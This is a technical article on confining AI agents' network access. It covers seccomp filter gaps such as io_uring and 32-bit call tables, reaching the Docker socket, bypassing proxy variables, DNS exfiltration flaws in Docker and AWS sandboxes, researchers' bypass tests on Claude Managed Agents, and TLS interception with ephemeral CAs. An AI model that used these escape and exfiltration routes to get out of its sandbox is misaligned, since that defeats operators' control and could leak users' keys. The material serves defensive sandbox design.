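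io_uring is a Linux interface for fast input and output. A program places requests in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out. These requests can open and connect a socket, so the program can get a connection without making the socket call that the filter checks. The filter can't read the requests because they are in memory. Both Codex and OpenShell therefore block io_uring itself. Some fast database and file software then has to use ordinary calls, but most programs are unaffected. A network namespace still applies to sockets opened through io_uring, which is one practical reason to use a namespace as well as a filter.

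A program can also try to use another process that has fewer restrictions. Linux lets debuggers read and change another process's memory, so a program might target a relay to the proxy. In April 2026 OpenAI found that another process under the same user account could potentially inspect or alter Codex's relays this way. It then blocked such access to the relays and extended its filter to cover the system calls that access another process's memory. The Linux kernel documentation warns against allowing ptrace, the main debugging call, in a sandbox that relies on seccomp unless the developer takes extreme care.

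System call numbers depend on the processor architecture, and many 64-bit kernels also run 32-bit programs, which use a different table of numbers. A filter that checks only the number might block call 41, which is `socket` on 64-bit x86, but miss a 32-bit program that makes the same request under another number. The Linux kernel documentation calls this the biggest pitfall in using seccomp and tells developers to always check the architecture first.

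32-bit x86 programs can open sockets through socketcall as well as socket, so adding the second table's number for socket isn't enough. Socketcall covers all socket operations and keeps their arguments behind a pointer, so a filter can tell that a program is opening a socket but not which family it belongs to. A third table, x32, has the same architecture code as ordinary 64-bit x86 and differs only in one high bit of the call number. The simplest fix is to refuse calls from every table except the one the sandbox supports, and to refuse calls with the x32 bit set. A filter that allows only listed calls already refuses x32 calls, but one that allows everything except a few named calls, like the example above, needs an extra rule.

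A program that can't reach the internet may still reach a service on the same machine that can. Docker, the container software, takes commands through a Unix socket, and any program that can send it commands can start a container with access to the host's files. Anthropic warns that allowing access to this socket effectively grants access to the host. The program ssh-agent, which holds a user's SSH login keys, also has a Unix socket.

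Making the file system read-only doesn't prevent this, because a program can connect to a socket file without changing it. The sandbox can refuse all Unix sockets or hide the socket files from the program. If the program needs one particular service, the sandbox has to check the socket's path, which a plain seccomp filter can't do. *landstrip*'s supervisor does check it, but doesn't check abstract sockets, which have no path. Newer kernels offer a cleaner solution through Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program restrict its own access to files and ports. Sakkinen reported in 2026 that Landlock rules for Unix sockets were due in Linux 7.1, and that landstrip already used them where the kernel supported them.

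### "System call filtering isn't a sandbox"

The Linux kernel documentation, in its section "What it isn't", describes seccomp as a way to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can reach, and so the number of kernel bugs it can exploit. It recommends other techniques for rules about a program's behaviour and the flow of information.

This is mostly not a problem for the products above, because they use seccomp for only a small part of their network restrictions. They can use it to stop a program from creating a Unix socket, since that rule depends on one number in one argument, which seccomp checks reliably. No system call filter can express a rule that a program may send data to PyPI but nowhere else, because that rule concerns the flow of information.

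In early February 2026, Bubblewrap was still an optional feature in Codex, so a default installation on Linux relied on seccomp alone to keep commands off the network. Until OpenAI added the three io_uring calls to the seccomp filter on 6 February, the filter refused ordinary internet sockets but could miss the same operation when a program requested it through io_uring's shared memory. The gap arose because whoever writes such a filter has to know every way a program can request an operation, and Linux keeps adding new ones.

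Removing the network with an empty namespace doesn't require a list of system calls to block, because any new internet socket a program obtains inside the namespace has no route. Filters are still needed because the namespace doesn't block socket files and often doesn't block vsock. A namespace also doesn't protect the kernel that enforces it, so a program with a working kernel exploit can escape. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* likewise explains that the Chrome browser combines mechanisms to confine the process and to reduce the kernel code exposed to attack.

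The example in the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* permits HTTPS by letting a program connect to port 443. The rule specifies a port but no server, so the program could reach any website over HTTPS. The proxy is therefore needed to restrict which websites the program can reach.

### What the controls cost

The best measurement of how much seccomp slows programs comes from gVisor, which uses a seccomp filter to restrict its own calls to the host's kernel. In February 2024, Perot timed a build of Abseil, Google's C++ library, in gVisor with its normal filter and again with one that allowed every call. The normal filter accounted for up to 3.4 seconds, or about 3.6% of the build time and about 15% of the time that gVisor added.

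These percentages imply that the build took about 94 seconds in gVisor and about 72 seconds outside it. gVisor therefore made the build roughly 30% slower, mostly because of system call handling rather than seccomp. The figures predate Perot's improvements, which cut the filter to less than a quarter of its former size. Perot notes that the overhead depends heavily on the platform and was lower in some other benchmarks.

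A filter that blocks a few socket families should slow a program much less than gVisor does. Since version 5.11, released in 2021, Linux examines each filter when a process installs it and identifies the calls that the filter always allows, whatever their arguments. It then skips the filter for those calls. Under the example filter, they include reads and writes, which a busy program makes constantly. The kernel still runs the filter each time a program requests a socket, but that takes nanoseconds, while setting up the connection usually takes milliseconds.

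A separate virtual machine can also start quickly. According to Anthropic's guide, as it stood in November 2026, the lightweight virtual machine software Firecracker can boot a guest in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, not counting the memory that the agent's programs use inside the guest.

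## Making the proxy the only way out

A proxy can apply rules only to the traffic that reaches it. In Cowork, the network namespace leaves programs no other route out. Environment variables give programs the proxy's address, but they would not restrict traffic on their own.

### What the proxy variables do

The main proxy variables, HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY, are a convention. Many web clients read them and send their requests to the address they contain, but the kernel doesn't enforce them, so a program can open a socket and connect directly to any server. simedw's blog post *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* gives a short Python program that does this even though every proxy variable is set.

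Harmless programs bypass the proxy too. Node's `fetch` ignores the proxy variables by default, although Anthropic notes that a setting in Node 24 and later turns on support. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes a setup in which Gradle, a build tool for Java, needed the proxy's address in its own settings file. An agent can also change the variables for any command it runs, or set NO_PROXY, which lists hosts that programs should contact directly.

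For programs that ignore the proxy environment variables, Anthropic suggests proxychains, which loads a library into the program and redirects its network calls. This helps with compatibility but doesn't enforce use of the proxy, because a program can bypass the library by making system calls directly.

The variables are still useful once something else blocks the direct route. simedw keeps them so that package managers and other tools can find the proxy without extra setup, but does not rely on them for security.

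### Four enforced routes

A sandbox with no network can still reach a proxy through a Unix socket, because a network namespace doesn't isolate socket files. In Anthropic's deployment guide, the operator starts a container with no network, runs the proxy on the host and mounts the proxy's socket file into the container. The container also needs a relay from a localhost port to the socket, like the socat relays in Cowork. Grida reports that sandbox-runtime bridges two proxies this way, one for HTTP and one for SOCKS5, which can relay any TCP connection.

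For a virtual machine with no external network interface, the proxy on the host listens for vsock connections. A vsock address combines a machine number and a port number, so the connection needs no IP address or route. The guest needs a relay because ordinary web clients don't use vsock. Someone with root in the guest still has no direct route out but can try other vsock ports, so the host should offer only the proxy over vsock.

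Containers can also share a network that has no route to the outside. simedw starts with Docker's version, called an internal network, and connects the proxy to both that network and an ordinary one. Programs in the sandbox can then send packets to the proxy but not directly to the outside, and they need no relay. The agent can still connect to any open port on the proxy's container and to any other container on the network. It may also reach services on the host through the host's address on that network, and firewall rules written for IPv4 don't apply to IPv6.

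simedw's production system closes these gaps with a firewall on the host. Each agent run has its own network, and the rules permit one destination, the proxy's address and port. A separate rule blocks other traffic to the host itself, and the network has IPv6 turned off. All of this assumes that the sandbox has no privileges to change the host's firewall.

Programs that ignore the proxy variables can't reach the internet under any of these arrangements, but transparent redirection lets them. GitHub uses it in a firewall for agents that run in GitHub Actions, its automated build service. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, rules in the agent's container rewrite the destination of every connection to port 80 or 443 to send it to the proxy program Squid. Setting NO_PROXY has no effect, because the rules rewrite the destination after the program has set it. A program that ignores the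 proxy variables sends no CONNECT request, so Squid has to take the destination's name from the start of the TLS connection or, for unencrypted requests, from a header.

Installing such rules takes administrator rights, and the agent must not be able to remove them. GitHub's container gives up the privilege to change its firewall once the rules are in place. A second set of rules, on the host, drops everything except traffic to the proxy and approved DNS servers. The agent therefore loses web access if the container's rules fail to load, and connections time out if Squid crashes. Someone would need root on the host to open a direct route.

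GitHub rejected using a network namespace with no outside connection, arguing that each child process of a tool server would need its own setup. Ordinary child processes don't need this, because Linux places them in their parent's network namespace. The objection is fair for containers that the agent starts, because Docker normally gives each one a separate namespace. GitHub's host rules cover those containers as well.

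Firewall rules inside a guest are easier to lose. INNOQ's setup runs coding agents in a virtual machine on a Mac, with Squid on the Mac and a firewall in the guest that blocks most direct connections. The agent runs without root so that it can't delete the rules. The rules also vanished at every reboot until the article's author added a service to reload them. If that service fails, the guest stays online and the command prompt flashes a warning. The author tried cutting off the network on failure, but this made the virtual machine unusable because the author's access to it ran over the same network.

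Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine and has to enforce its rules on the host, because the agent can use administrator rights inside the guest. In November 2026, Docker's *Isolation layers* described a forward proxy for programs configured to use one and a transparent proxy for the rest. Both apply the network policy, but only the forward proxy adds login keys for AI services. A program that ignores the proxy environment variables may therefore reach an AI service but fail to log in.

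An earlier version had no transparent proxy. In March 2026, Docker's *Network policies* stated that all traffic leaving the sandbox had to use the HTTP proxy. OpenClaw, an agent built on Node, ignored HTTP_PROXY, so Docker wrote a bridge of about 20 lines to run it.

| Design | What blocks a direct connection | What the operator needs | Who looks up outside names | Programs that ignore the proxy variables |
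|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix socket | A network namespace with no outside route | The proxy's socket file in the sandbox and a relay | The proxy | Fail |
| vsock | The guest has no network interface | A vsock device, a relay in the guest and a proxy on the host | The proxy | Fail |
| Internal container network | No outside route, plus a host firewall | A proxy attached to two networks | The proxy, once the operator removes the local resolver | Fail |
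| Transparent redirection | Rules that redirect or drop packets | Administrator rights during setup, and rules the agent can't change | The program, through a resolver that the operator supplies | Work on redirected ports |

### Who looks up names

The proxy looks up the name in a CONNECT request, so the sandbox needs no resolver. simedw removes the resolver and writes the proxy's address into a file in the container so that programs can still find the proxy. Some clients, including Claude Code, try to look up the destination anyway and need a setting to stop them.

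Looking up names at the proxy also lets it check the address before connecting. The proxy can refuse a permitted name that points to a private network, and otherwise connect to the exact address it checked. If the sandbox did the lookup, the name might be on the allowlist while the connection went to an unrelated address.

With transparent redirection, the program isn't configured to use the proxy, so it looks up the destination's IP address before it opens a connection. A DNS resolver in or near the sandbox has to answer that lookup.

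An open DNS resolver lets a program send data out even if every other connection fails. When the resolver doesn't know a name, it sends that name in a query to the domain's name server, which the domain's owner controls. A program can therefore put data in the name, and the owner will receive it without the program contacting the owner's server directly. One lookup carries little data, but it can be enough for a password or API key.

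Sending all queries to a trusted resolver doesn't fix this. GitHub's firewall permits DNS only to named servers, Google's by default, and GitHub presents this as a defence against exfiltration. The rule stops queries sent directly to an attacker's server, but Google's resolver will normally forward queries about the attacker's domain, so the firewall as GitHub describes it leaves the channel open. INNOQ's firewall allows DNS to every address, which the article lists as something to tighten. To close the channel, the operator has to check names against the allowlist before the resolver forwards them, or let only the proxy resolve names.

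Docker has had this fault in two products. Go Vulnerability Database's *GO-2024-2659* (2024) records that Docker's background service could forward queries from internal networks to outside name servers, because it sent them from the host, bypassing the container's routing. Docker fixed that, but Docker Sandboxes later had a similar flaw: its allowlist covered web requests, but its resolver passed any name to the host's resolver without checking the list. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the flaw affected versions from 0.13.0 until the fix in 0.33.0, and the resolver now applies the network policy.

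Amazon Web Services (AWS) had the same problem in Code Interpreter, its hosted sandbox for code that agents write. In March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that researchers had shown that data could be smuggled out through DNS in a mode that restricted other connections. On 26 April, Gebala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) found that this mode no longer resolved external domain names.

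But a different mode still resolved public domain names. This mode places the sandbox in the customer's own private network, which Gebala had set up without an internet connection. A lookup of google.com succeeded, although a TCP connection to the resulting address timed out. By default, Amazon's resolver answers queries from a private network even when the network has no route out. Gebala then added a DNS firewall that permitted only Amazon's own names and repeated the test, and the lookup failed. Because nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that queries were getting out through the resolver. Gebala didn't set up a server to receive data, so the test shows that the path was open but doesn't demonstrate data theft.

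### UDP, SSH and databases

A CONNECT tunnel carries TCP, so UDP traffic can't pass through an ordinary web proxy. simedw's firewall drops all UDP traffic. Docker Sandboxes blocks it by default and offers UDP support as an experimental option. Programs that can use only UDP stop working when it is blocked. HTTP/3 also fails, but most users won't notice because clients normally fall back to an older version of HTTP over TCP.

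The designs also block ICMP, the protocol behind ping, because it too can carry data out. releasealert.dev's *docker/sbx-releases* describes a fault that made Docker Sandboxes apply this block when creating a network but not when rebuilding it after a restart. A test after a restart would have caught both this fault and the missing rules in INNOQ's guest.

SSH, the protocol for remote logins that Git can also use, runs over TCP but doesn't send the server's name in a form that a proxy can check. GitHub's firewall drops SSH traffic, so Git has to use HTTPS. Docker Sandboxes permits SSH only if the user adds a rule with the destination's IP address and port, according to Docker's *Local policy*. SSH can also pass through a CONNECT tunnel if the user configures the client for it and the proxy accepts SSH's usual port, 22, but INNOQ's proxy accepts only port 443.

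Database drivers usually open a TCP connection themselves and don't read HTTP_PROXY. The hosting company Vercel found that a conventional HTTP proxy breaks connections to the databases Redis and Postgres. Its sandbox instead has a firewall that reads the server name at the start of a TLS connection, which works for any protocol inside TLS. This doesn't work for unencrypted database connections, so Vercel lets users permit ranges of IP addresses for those. Its domain rules don't apply within a permitted range, and address rules need updating whenever the service moves.

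Docker Sandboxes forwards database traffic transparently if the policy permits the destination. The connection can still fail on a company network that requires all traffic to go through the company's own proxy. According to Docker's *Architecture*, Docker can hand only HTTP and HTTPS traffic to such a proxy.

### Tests of Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents in containers on its own servers. In April, Pluto Security (2026) tested whether programs in these containers could bypass the egress proxy. The researchers chose the limited network mode and listed one permitted host, api.github.com. Anthropic adds some hosts of its own to this list.

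The container had few internal restrictions. The agent ran as root with no seccomp filter, and gVisor handled its system calls. Ten environment variables contained the proxy's address, and an eleventh repeated it in the format Java uses. The address included a signed token, which the proxy checked on each request. When the researchers tried a token from one container in another, the proxy rejected it.

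The researchers first removed the proxy variables. Name lookup failed because the container's resolver settings were empty. They then tried direct TCP connections to known public IP addresses, which need no lookup, but these timed out.

They also tried 169.254.169.254, where cloud providers offer a metadata service to the machines they host. This service can give out temporary login keys for the cloud account, so a sandbox should normally block it. The container's NO_PROXY setting listed this address, so web clients would skip the proxy and contact it directly. gVisor permitted the connect() call and, by Pluto Security's account, the first packet left the container, but no reply came. Private network addresses behaved the same way.

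Pluto Security attributes the timeouts to a packet filter on a network gateway. That is plausible, but a firewall on the machine running the container would cause the same timeouts inside the container. The difference hardly matters for a program in the sandbox, since both are outside the container.

In another test, the researchers pointed the proxy variables at their own server. The attempt failed, which Pluto Security attributes to the missing name lookup. That explanation is incomplete because an attacker could use an IP address instead of a name, and the firewall would still block the connection. A later Pluto Security guide lists three controls: the missing resolver, the firewall and the token check. Only the firewall forces traffic through the proxy, because a program with an IP address doesn't need the resolver and one that avoids the proxy never faces the token check.

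The published tests cover name lookup and TCP, but not UDP, IPv6 or an attempt to use root to change the container's routes. They were for the limited mode, whereas the default in April was unrestricted access. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* still offered both modes and recommended the limited one unless the agent had to reach sites that the operator couldn't list in advance. A blocked request on port 80 or 443 now returns an error that names the host, which is easier to diagnose than a timeout.

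The tests show that a design can work without blocking system calls if the network outside the sandbox forces traffic through the proxy. Programs in Managed Agents could create internet sockets and call connect(), but their packets reached only the proxy.

Cowork's January version could not have dropped its inner restrictions in the same way, because the Mac forwarded the guest's packets to any destination.

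## Reading HTTPS traffic with an ephemeral certificate authority

A CONNECT tunnel hides the contents of an HTTPS request from the proxy. To read them, the operator needs a certificate authority (CA) that programs in the guest trust. But anyone who holds the CA's private key can impersonate any website to those programs.

### Interception step by step

Suppose a program in the guest sends a request to api.example.com through an intercepting proxy.

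1. The proxy generates a key pair for its CA. It keeps the private key and puts the public key in a certificate, which it signs itself. According to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, this certificate needs one marking that identifies its owner as a CA and another that permits its key to sign certificates.
2. A process with administrator rights adds the certificate, without the private key, to the guest's trust store. In Cowork, coworkd carries out these first two steps at every boot.
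3. The program sends a CONNECT request for api.example.com. The proxy checks the name against the allowlist and replies that the tunnel is open. But instead of relaying the data that follows, it handles the data itself.
4. The program sends its ClientHello to begin the TLS handshake. mitmproxy pauses here, connects to the real server and reads the names in its certificate so that it can copy them.
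5. The proxy makes a certificate for the host. The code in Zerobox generates a new key pair, adds the host's name or IP address, limits the certificate to identifying servers and signs it with the CA's key.
6. The program checks that the certificate covers api.example.com and leads to a CA in its trust store. It also checks the proxy's signature over the handshake, which the proxy can make because it holds the new certificate's private key. The program then sends its request.
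7. The proxy decrypts the request, applies its rules and sends the request to the real server over a second TLS session. It handles the response the same way in reverse.

The program verifies only the first of the two sessions. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that the client cannot independently validate the real server and may not see which protocol and ciphers the second session uses. The proxy must therefore check the server's certificate as carefully as the program would have. A proxy that contacts the server first, as mitmproxy does, can do this before the program sends any data.

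If the proxy doesn't check the server's certificate, an attacker between the proxy and the server can present an invalid one, and the program will still receive a valid certificate from the proxy. PrivDog, a consumer program that intercepted HTTPS, had this flaw. Its users saw no warning on any site with an invalid certificate, according to tlseminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*.

### What a tunnel reveals

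In *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna examined Claude Code's traffic first without decrypting it and then with mitmproxy. The encrypted capture contained 13 server names: eight for Anthropic's API, three for a tool server that the user had configured, one for a logging service and one for example.com, which Claude had been asked to fetch. The example.com entry showed, without decryption, that Claude Code's WebFetch tool connects directly from the user's computer.

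McCanna then had Claude Code trust mitmproxy's CA and repeated the exercise. The decrypted traffic included the full request to example.com and the page that came back. It also included the prompts, tool calls and API key that Claude Code sends to Anthropic.

| Information | Proxy with a CONNECT tunnel | Intercepting proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Host name and port that the program requests | Visible | Visible |
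| Timing and amount of data in each direction | Visible | Visible |
| Server's certificate | Hidden in TLS 1.3 | Visible |
| Page or function requested | Hidden | Visible |
| Headers, including API keys | Hidden | Visible |
| Contents of uploads and responses | Hidden | Visible |

An operator can detect some misuse from the amount of data alone. If an agent uploads two gigabytes to a package registry from which it should only download, the operator can tell that something is wrong without reading the upload. A stolen password is too small to detect this way. A tunnelling proxy also relies on the host name the program gives it, which may differ from the site that handles the request (domain fronting).

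### What makes a CA ephemeral

Cowork's ephemeral CA lasts for one boot of the virtual machine, its private key exists only in memory, and only the guest trusts it. Each property limits a different risk, and a CA can have one without the others.

Software developers don't always use "ephemeral" this way. In the source code of Starpod's proxy, which replaces tokens with real secrets in outgoing requests, the word refers to the certificates made for individual hosts. The proxy's CA stays on disk and signs new certificates each time the proxy runs. Discarding the host certificates adds little protection, because anyone with the CA's key can make more. The pkg.go.dev documentation for another agent proxy, which keeps its CA in a directory, accurately describes that CA as long-lived. mitmproxy also creates its CA once and saves the key in the user's home directory.

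A CA's effective lifetime depends on what happens to its private key, so the expiry date on its certificate is a poor guide. If the proxy destroys the only copy of the key at shutdown, nobody can sign with it afterwards, even if the certificate is valid for another ten years. Anyone who has copied the key can forge certificates that clients accept until the CA's certificate expires or every client stops trusting it.

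If the guest's system disk survives a restart, software that creates a new CA at each boot must also remove or overwrite the previous boot's certificate. Otherwise, old CAs accumulate in the trust store, and the guest still trusts certificates signed with a key stolen during an earlier boot. Pluto Security's account covers installing each new certificate in Cowork but not removing the old one.

Keeping the key in memory also doesn't guarantee that it stays off the disk. Hibernating the computer or saving a snapshot of a running virtual machine can write the contents of memory, including the key, to a file that may end up in a backup.

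### What a stolen key permits

Someone who steals the CA's private key can sign a certificate for any website. To use it in an attack, they must also be able to intercept the connection between the victim and that website, and the victim's software must trust the CA. The stolen key can't decrypt recorded traffic, because the CA only uses it to sign certificates, and an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake derives its encryption keys from a fresh key exchange for each connection.

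Suppose a developer has installed a long-lived interception CA on a laptop, and a thief uses malware to copy its key from the disk. Six months later, the laptop joins a hotel network that the thief controls. The thief makes a certificate for the developer's bank, and the browser accepts it. This could go on for years. *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors* (Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone, 2024) puts the validity of some interception products' root certificates at around ten years.

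They also warn that the certificate stays in the trust store after the product stops working, for example because its licence has expired. The developer may have forgotten about the product by then. The risk is greater if a vendor uses the same key pair in every installation, because someone who steals the key from one customer can use it against the others. mitmproxy avoids this by generating a separate key on each device.

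If an attacker steals the key from Cowork's coworkd process, the user's browser still rejects certificates signed with it, because only the guest trusts the CA. If the guest restarts after an eight-hour working day and discards the old certificate, the attacker has at most eight hours to use the key, compared with nearly 88,000 hours for a ten-year CA.

The attacker may gain almost nothing even during those hours. If coworkd runs in the guest, reading its memory normally requires root access there. An attacker with root can already install another CA or read the agent's data before any program encrypts it. The ephemeral design helps more against someone who later obtains a disk image or a backup, because neither contains the key. Generating the key at boot also means Anthropic doesn't have to ship the same key in every customer's disk image.

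### The key in Managed Agents

In Claude Managed Agents, programs receive certificates issued by "sandbox-egress-production TLS Inspection CA". Pluto Security inferred from this name that the CA lasts longer than Cowork's. This is plausible because "production" suggests a CA for the whole service rather than for one session, but a name is weak evidence. Comparing the CA certificates from two sessions started weeks apart would show whether the sessions share a CA.

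In Managed Agents, the proxy runs in Anthropic's cloud, outside the agent's container, so root access in the container doesn't expose the CA's key. Root access in Cowork's guest probably does, unless the proxy runs on the host, where Pluto Security places it. The key should therefore be much harder to steal in Managed Agents, but a theft could affect many more customers if their containers all trust the same CA. The thief would also have to intercept traffic between those containers and the servers they contact, which probably means breaking into Anthropic's network.

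| System | How long the CA lasts | Where the private key is | What trusts the CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork | One boot | In coworkd's memory, probably inside the guest | The guest |
| Managed Agents | Apparently many sessions | Outside the container, in Anthropic's cloud | Agents' containers |
| mitmproxy | Until its user replaces it | In a file in the user's home directory | Any device on which the user installs it |

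An operator can combine the advantages of both designs by keeping a long-lived root key in protected storage and giving each proxy a subordinate CA that expires within hours or days. Containers then need to trust only the root, and a key stolen from a proxy soon becomes useless.

### Which connections Cowork decrypts

Pluto Security checked certificates inside the guest and found that Cowork decrypts traffic to api.anthropic.com but tunnels traffic to GitHub, PyPI and npm without decrypting it. The four outside hosts it checked (PyPI uses two) had certificates from the public authorities Sectigo, GlobalSign and Google Trust Services.

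This is strong evidence, because a proxy can't present GitHub's genuine certificate and also decrypt the connection. It would have to sign the handshake with GitHub's private key, which it doesn't have.

Pluto Security concludes that the proxy tunnels every allowed host except api.anthropic.com. That conclusion goes a little beyond the four outside hosts Pluto lists, and the January code sent requests for several of Anthropic's domains to the intercepting proxy. It is therefore safer to say that the proxy intercepts only Anthropic's own traffic than that it intercepts only traffic to api.anthropic.com.

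The restriction is in the proxy's settings. Unless the CA's certificate limits which names the CA can issue certificates for, the guest would also accept a certificate from the CA for GitHub, so Anthropic could extend interception in an update without changing the trust store. X.509, the standard format for certificates, allows such a limit, called a name constraint. If the constraint permitted only anthropic.com, a stolen CA key couldn't be used to impersonate other sites to programs that enforce the constraint.

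Pluto Security reports that the proxy for Managed Agents decrypts every request, but the published output shows the certificate issuer for only one connection. Pluto Security withdrew the same claim about Cowork after checking each host, so the claim about Managed Agents needs the same check.

### Selective or blanket interception

Users lose very little privacy through Cowork's choice. A request to api.anthropic.com ends at Anthropic's servers, so decrypting it on the way reveals nothing that Anthropic wouldn't receive anyway. The proxy needs to read these requests to check their session tokens. It doesn't need to read requests to GitHub or PyPI, and tunneling them lets the program verify the real server itself. Programs with their own lists of certificate authorities also keep working, and someone who takes over the proxy can't simply read the passwords and source code that pass through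 it.

One reason to decrypt all traffic is that the same site can have both harmless and harmful uses. An agent may need to read issues on GitHub but have no reason to publish a file there. Both actions can use the same host, and a tunnelling proxy can't distinguish them. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends that operators use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic if they need stronger guarantees than a host name check gives. Decryption also lets the proxy insert secrets that the sandbox never holds, and it gives investigators a record of what data left the sandbox.

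Reading the traffic doesn't stop leaks by itself. A filter that looks for passwords will miss one that a program has compressed or encrypted before sending. Rules about which functions an agent may call are more dependable because the proxy doesn't have to recognise a secret, but someone has to write them for each service.

A proxy that decrypts traffic doesn't necessarily screen uploads. Claude Code's proxy decrypts nothing by default. An experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, makes it decrypt traffic to replace placeholders with real credentials, but Anthropic notes that this adds no content filtering. Claude Code ignores the setting in a repository's own files, so a downloaded project can't turn it on.

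Selective interception seems the better default for a product on someone's own computer. A company whose agents handle customer records has more reason to decrypt everything, if it has rules that use the contents. Without such rules, it takes on the drawbacks of interception and gets only a log.

Some operators can avoid the choice by giving the agent a custom tool that passes requests to a service outside the sandbox, as Anthropic's guide describes. The service logs in and contacts the destination itself, so it can inspect the request before encryption and no proxy has to impersonate the destination. But someone has to build a tool for each destination, whereas an intercepting proxy handles any destination that uses HTTP.

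### Programs that reject the proxy's certificate

Some programs don't trust a CA installed in the guest's trust store because they keep their own list of authorities. Java keeps its list in a separate file, and mitmproxy's instructions use a Java tool to add a certificate to it. Node needs an environment variable, `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`, that points to the extra certificate. Claude Code has this problem on company networks that intercept HTTPS. Cato Networks' *Fixing TLS inspection Issues for Claude Code* tells administrators to set `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` permanently and restart the program.

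When a program fails because it doesn't trust the CA, the proper fix is to add the CA to every list of trusted CAs that programs in the sandbox use. With a per-boot CA, the software has to do this at every start, which is easy to get wrong when an agent can install a new language or tool mid-session. Turning off certificate checking in the failing program also removes the error, but the program will then accept a certificate from anyone.

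On a Mac, a program that uses the system's list of trusted CAs may still fail to verify certificates because the sandbox interferes. Anthropic reports that Go tools, such as GitHub's gh, may fail this way inside Claude Code's sandbox. For users with an intercepting proxy and their own CA, it suggests the `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` setting. This loosens the network boundary, so an operator can end up weakening the sandbox to make TLS interception work.

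**Certificate pinning** makes interception fail by design. A pinned program accepts only a particular key or certificate for a server, so adding a CA to the trust store makes no difference. mitmproxy users can either let the connection through unread or modify the program. An operator of an agent sandbox can also refuse the connection, which is the safer default if the security policy depends on reading traffic, because traffic to exempted hosts is not inspected.

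*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) explains that Chrome, Firefox and Safari enforced certificate pins only when the certificate chained to an authority that came with the browser or operating system. They skipped the check for a CA that an administrator had installed. Interception uses this kind of CA, so pinning in these browsers did not block it.

**Client certificates** fail for a different reason. In mutual TLS, the server also requests a certificate from the client, and the client proves its identity by signing the handshake with its private key. Interception produces two different handshakes, so the proxy can't pass the client's signature on to the server. The proxy needs the client's certificate and private key, which mitmproxy has an option for supplying, by host name if necessary.

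Moving the client's key to the proxy stops code in the sandbox from stealing it, but any program that can reach the proxy may then be able to act under the client's identity. mitmproxy can request a certificate from each program, but it doesn't validate the identity in that certificate, so it can't use it to tell authorised programs from others. The operator needs another check, such as a separate proxy for each agent.

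### Encrypted Client Hello

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the server name that the ClientHello normally exposes. The current standard is *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9849 in March 2026.

The client gets the public key of the company that hosts the site, usually from DNS. It then writes two ClientHello messages. The inner message contains the real server name, and the client encrypts this message with the host's key. The outer message carries the encrypted one, along with a public name that many sites share. For sites hosted by Cloudflare, an observer sees only the name cloudflare-ech.com.

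A proxy that receives CONNECT requests still gets the hostname when a connection uses Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), because the program sends it before TLS begins. ECH matters more for a transparent proxy, which has to get the hostname from the ClientHello, where only the public name is readable. If that public name isn't on the allowlist, the proxy refuses the connection even if the operator meant to allow the site.

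An intercepting proxy can't decrypt the inner message either. Under the standard, it ignores the part it doesn't understand and answers with a certificate for the public name. If the client accepts that certificate, it treats ECH as disabled by the server, drops the connection before sending any data and should try again without ECH, which reveals the real name to the proxy. If the client doesn't trust the proxy's CA, the connection fails, so a stranger on the network can't turn ECH off in the same way.

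Proxy developers could easily get this exchange wrong. If a proxy issues its certificate for the name in the CONNECT request, the certificate will fail the client's check, because the client expects the public name at this stage. A transparent proxy that immediately refuses unlisted names will also prevent the retry. Developers can test the exchange by using a client that supports ECH to connect to an allowed site that uses it.

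ECH is common in browsers but rare on servers outside Cloudflare. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues) reports that in February 2025, ECH was active on 1.1 million (8.2%) of 13.4 million domains taken from lists of popular sites, and that Cloudflare accounted for 99.99% of those with active ECH. About one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day between April and September 2025.

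The tools that agents run are further behind in supporting ECH. Most command-line programs on Linux use the OpenSSL library for TLS. In *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, Ristić (2026) reported in April that OpenSSL had only just added ECH, in version 4.0. Ristić expects the release to take years to spread through operating systems. Programs written in Go can already use ECH because Go has its own TLS library. But programs usually get ECH keys through DNS, which isn't available in a sandbox without a resolver, so few programs behind a CONNECT proxy are likely to use ECH for now.

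An operator can prevent it in several ways. Ristić describes removing the ECH keys from DNS answers and intercepting TLS with a custom root certificate. Rescorla and colleagues also mention disabling ECH through group policy on managed computers, which works only if the client obeys the policy. Blocking every ClientHello that contains the ECH extension would break ordinary traffic, because many clients send a dummy version of the extension even when they have no key. The designers intended this, so that networks couldn't block ECH alone.

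### What interception has cost in practice

Durumeric and colleagues made the best-known measurement of the damage, using nearly eight billion TLS handshakes. Each browser starts a TLS connection in a characteristic way, so if a request was labeled as coming from Firefox but its handshake didn't look like Firefox's, something had intercepted the connection.

| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
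|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, US traffic | 10.9% | 54% |

Between 10% and 40% of the intercepted connections offered ciphers known to be broken. The researchers also tested products directly in early 2016. With default settings, 11 of 12 corporate devices exposed connections to known attacks, and five introduced severe flaws, such as failing to validate certificates correctly. Eighteen of 20 security programs for personal computers made connections less secure.

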